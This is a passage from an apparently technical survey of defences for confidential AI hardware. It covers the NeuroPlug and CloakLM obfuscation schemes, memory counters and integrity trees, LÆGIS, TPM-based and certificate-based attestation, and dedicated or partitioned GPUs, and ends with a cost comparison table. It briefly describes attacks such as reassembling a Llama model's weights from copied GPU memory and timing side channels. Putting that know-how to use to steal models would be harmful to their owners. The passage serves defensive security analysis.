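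Here X is the layer's real size, C is the fraction left after compression and N is the added padding. Suppose the observer sees 50 units. A layer of 100 units compressed to 40%, with 10 units of padding, would explain this, and so would a layer of 200 units compressed to 20% with the same padding. Repeating the measurement may reveal the typical padding but does not show X and C separately. The settings that control the padding are part of the encrypted model, so knowing the chip's design does not reveal them.

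Compression can create the kind of leak that HuffDuff exploited, because the compressed size depends on the data. NeuroPlug mixes dummy data into the first layer before compressing it, since an attacker has the most control there.

The researchers calculated that an attacker would have to try about 10²⁶ combinations of layer sizes for AlexNet and 10⁷⁰ for VGG-16. Hua and colleagues had narrowed AlexNet to 24 possibilities. The new figures depend on how well an attacker can predict the compression, and the researchers assumed that data could shrink by a factor of 1.5 to 40. Weights that already use only half a byte each probably compress much less, which would leave the attacker fewer combinations to try.

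NeuroPlug ran about 15% faster than DNNCloak in simulation, mainly because compression reduced the traffic. An observer can still tell that a network has connections that skip layers, but can't easily tell where they start. The researchers did not report results for transformers and excluded attacks that measure power or electromagnetic signals.

### Scattering a model across GPU memory

CloakLM is a software defence for language models on ordinary GPUs. It leaves the weights unencrypted but makes them difficult to reassemble. Serving software normally stores a model in continuous stretches of memory. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the model over separate 2 MB pages. The GPU's address tables keep track of the pages, so the model runs as before.

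*CloakLM* assumes an attacker outside the machine that runs the model's software, such as someone with a probe on PCIe, another tenant's GPU on the same link, or another host that finds a way to read the GPU's memory. The attacker gets the raw bytes but not the table that shows their order. Anyone who controls the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor or GPU drivers can read that table, so *CloakLM* treats all three as trustworthy. It therefore offers no protection from a hostile operator, whom a TEE is meant to exclude.

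The researchers copied GPU memory and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without the defence, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. A 64 MB model occupies 32 pages, which have about 10³⁵ possible orders. But the pages still contain readable weights, so an attacker who learns to recognise from their contents which pages belong together could discard most of those orders.

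For the PCIe attack, the researchers emulated the probe by recording the order, size and timing of transfers in software. Shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of a stolen two-category classifier from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues also used kernel launch commands, which contain the addresses of each layer's data. The emulation omitted those commands, so it probably understates what a real probe could recover. *CloakLM* argues that current serving software exposes less of this information because it records kernel launches and replays them together.

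Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and had no measurable effect on response times. CloakLM can also fill PCIe with meaningless traffic. This increased the time to copy out 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, but added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to the model's own loading time, or about two and a half minutes for a 140 GB model.

### Detecting stale or altered memory

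The older protection against stale data, which attacks such as DDRop rely on, combines counters, tags and a tree.

Each block of memory gets a counter that increases with every write and is used to encrypt the block. Writing the same value twice then produces different ciphertexts, which defeats dictionary attacks such as TEE.fail. A tag computed from the data, the counter and a secret key shows whether anyone has changed the block.

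An interposer could still put back an old block together with its old counter and tag, and all three would match. To prevent this, the CPU protects the counters with further counters, arranged in a tree. One node might cover eight blocks, and the node above it eight of those nodes. The top of the tree stays inside the CPU, where an interposer cannot reach it. If the interposer discards a write, the old block no longer matches the counters above it, and the check fails.

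The tree grows with the memory. If each node covers eight below it, 128 MB of 64-byte blocks needs seven levels and 1 TB needs twelve. A CPU can cache parts of the tree, but large programs that jump around in memory will often need parts it has not cached. Yang and Jog note in *LÆGIS* that Intel's original SGX design reserved 25% of its protected memory for this information. The same share of a 2 TB server's memory would be 500 GB. Even without a tree, storing counters separately increased memory accesses by 31–35% in the SEAL simulations.

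Intel has since discontinued the PC version of SGX that had this protection, partly because of its speed, according to Sakurai.

#### Keeping the counters in HBM

Yang and Jog avoid the tree by storing counters in HBM, inside the GPU's package. If nobody can alter HBM, the GPU can trust those counters without checking them. Yang and Jog presented the design in June 2026 for programs that need more memory than the GPU has, so that pages move back and forth between the GPU and the host.

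The matching counters in NVIDIA's current confidential mode stay synchronized only if the CPU and GPU encrypt and decrypt pages in the same order. The CPU therefore cannot encrypt a page until it has determined which one the GPU will request next. Yang and Jog measured an encryption speed of only 1.3 GB per second for these transfers on a real system, and found that the CPU was often idle between batches of requests.

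LÆGIS gives each page its own number, stored in HBM, so the CPU can encrypt pages in advance and in any order. Each number takes 12 bytes and covers a 2 MB page, so 2 TB of host memory would need only about 11 MB of storage for the numbers. Giving every 64-byte block its own number would take about 375 GB.

In simulation, programs that moved pages this way ran on average 2.2 times as fast as under the current confidential mode, and 2.7 times as fast with more aggressive loading of nearby pages. LÆGIS reduces the slowdown from existing protection, but it does not change how the CPU encrypts its own DDR5 memory, so attacks such as DDRop would still work against that memory.

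### Checking who has the machine

Existing server CPUs cannot detect these attacks, so some researchers try to confirm that the machine is somewhere an attacker cannot reach. An ordinary attestation report does not show this.

Rezabek and colleagues add evidence from a TPM, a security component that records fingerprints of the software a machine starts with and signs them. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's identity. The confidential VM includes a fingerprint of the TPM's signing key in its own attestation report, and the customer checks that the two sets of software records match. The scheme is meant to catch an operator who runs the VM on a machine at home but presents TPM evidence from a real data centre.

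The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. When customers rent an entire physical server, the hardware can block use of the signing key if the host's software has changed. When the provider runs the host, the customer has to rely more on the provider to set up the TPM correctly. The scheme does not yet work on AMD's processors because they do not record enough about a VM's software while it is running.

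Sakurai's TEE Anchor identifies a machine by the unique number in its processor's attestation evidence, and does not use a TPM. An organisation signs a certificate for each processor it manages, and a customer accepts a machine only if its processor's number matches a valid certificate. The organisation can cancel the certificate when it sells the machine or suspects an attack.

This check also limits the damage from a stolen attestation key. Intel's certificate links the key to the processor's number, so an attacker who extracts the key from a server at home can forge reports only for that server, which no trusted organisation will have certified. But if someone extracts a key from a certified machine, the forged reports will work until the organisation cancels that machine's certificate.

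TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to each check in the prototype. For Rezabek and colleagues' system, Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds for a report from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. A customer normally makes these checks when opening a connection, so neither system's delay should matter much to an AI service. Neither scheme certifies the GPU.

Chip makers offer narrower versions. AMD lets registered cloud providers use signing keys that identify the provider, and Intel supplies software that lets owners certify their Intel machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the protocol by Rezabek and colleagues, keeps a shared register of machines and their locations. Adding a machine requires evidence such as a visit by members, followed by a majority vote.

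#### Trusting the operator again

These schemes ask customers to trust the operator's physical security, its supply chain and its honesty in issuing certificates.

A cloud company's certificate that a machine is in its building still requires the customer to trust the company, which TEEs were meant to make unnecessary. The certificate doesn't protect against a technician at the company who installs an interposer, or a government that orders the company to cooperate. It therefore doesn't help customers whose main worry is the cloud company itself.

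The TEE still keeps the provider's administrators and remote intruders out of the VM's memory, so the customer has to trust the people who can open the server but not everyone who can log in to it. For blockchain services and open GPU marketplaces, the alternative is often an anonymous operator who keeps the machine at home, so a certificate from a known data centre is a clear improvement. However, the certificate is a weaker assurance than protection from the operator, and a provider that relies on it should say so.

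### Dedicated machines and partitions

Renting a whole server keeps out tenants who spy by timing, and it costs nothing extra for a language model that needs the whole server anyway. It is expensive for small workloads, though. Shao and colleagues collected prices for ordinary cloud computing, in which the cheapest dedicated machine costs 13 to 19 times as much as running a modest workload on a shared service.

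Partitioning a GPU with MIG costs less than dedicating a machine to one customer, because several customers can pay for the same chip. It prevents attacks through a shared cache, such as SPARLEAK, but other signals can still reveal which model a neighbour is running and roughly how much text it handles. A service might accept that risk if its choice of model is public. A company has a better reason to pay for a dedicated machine if it is hiding an unreleased model or if its users could be harmed by someone learning the length of their answers.

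Operators can reduce other leaks by restricting performance counters and by placing tenants on separate memory controllers. Tenants can also pad their memory footprint, though this adds traffic. Removing accurate clocks is harder. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables one method of timing GPU work to prevent timing attacks, but Asad and Grunseid measured with another clock on the same GPU.

### The defences compared

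The costs below come from different machines and workloads, so they are only a rough guide to which defence is cheaper.

| Defence | Attackers it addresses | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's confidential mode on the B200 | Operator; person with a probe on PCIe or NVLink | About 1–3% for well-configured services with long answers; up to 39% with unmodified software; 11–24% for training | Deployed |
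| SEAL | Person who records data on a GDDR bus | 5–7% | Simulation |
| Oblivious RAM | Person or operator who can see addresses | About 240 transfers per useful block, calculated for Llama-3-70B's weights | Prototypes for databases |
| NeuroPlug | Person or operator who can see an accelerator's addresses and timing | About 15% faster than DNNCloak | Simulation |
| CloakLM | Person with a probe on PCIe; outsider who copies GPU memory; not the host's operator | No measurable delay in use; up to 1.1 seconds per gigabyte when loading | Prototype on real GPUs, with an emulated probe |
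| Counters with an integrity tree | Person who records, alters or replays memory traffic | 25% of protected memory in the original SGX | Deployed on PCs, now discontinued |
| LÆGIS | Same as confidential mode | Runs 2.2 times as fast as current confidential mode when pages move between host and GPU | Simulation |
| TPM evidence (Rezabek and colleagues) | Person who passes off their own machine as a cloud server; not the cloud's own technicians | About 300–550 milliseconds per TPM report | Prototype on Google Cloud |
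| TEE Anchor | Person who passes off their own machine as a trusted organisation's; not that organisation's technicians | About 5 milliseconds per check | Prototype |
| Dedicated server | Tenant on the same machine | Nothing extra for a model that fills the server; 13–19 times the price for a modest CPU workload | Deployed |
| MIG partitions | Tenant who spies through GPU caches; some timing signals remain | Each tenant gets only a fixed part of the GPU | Deployed |
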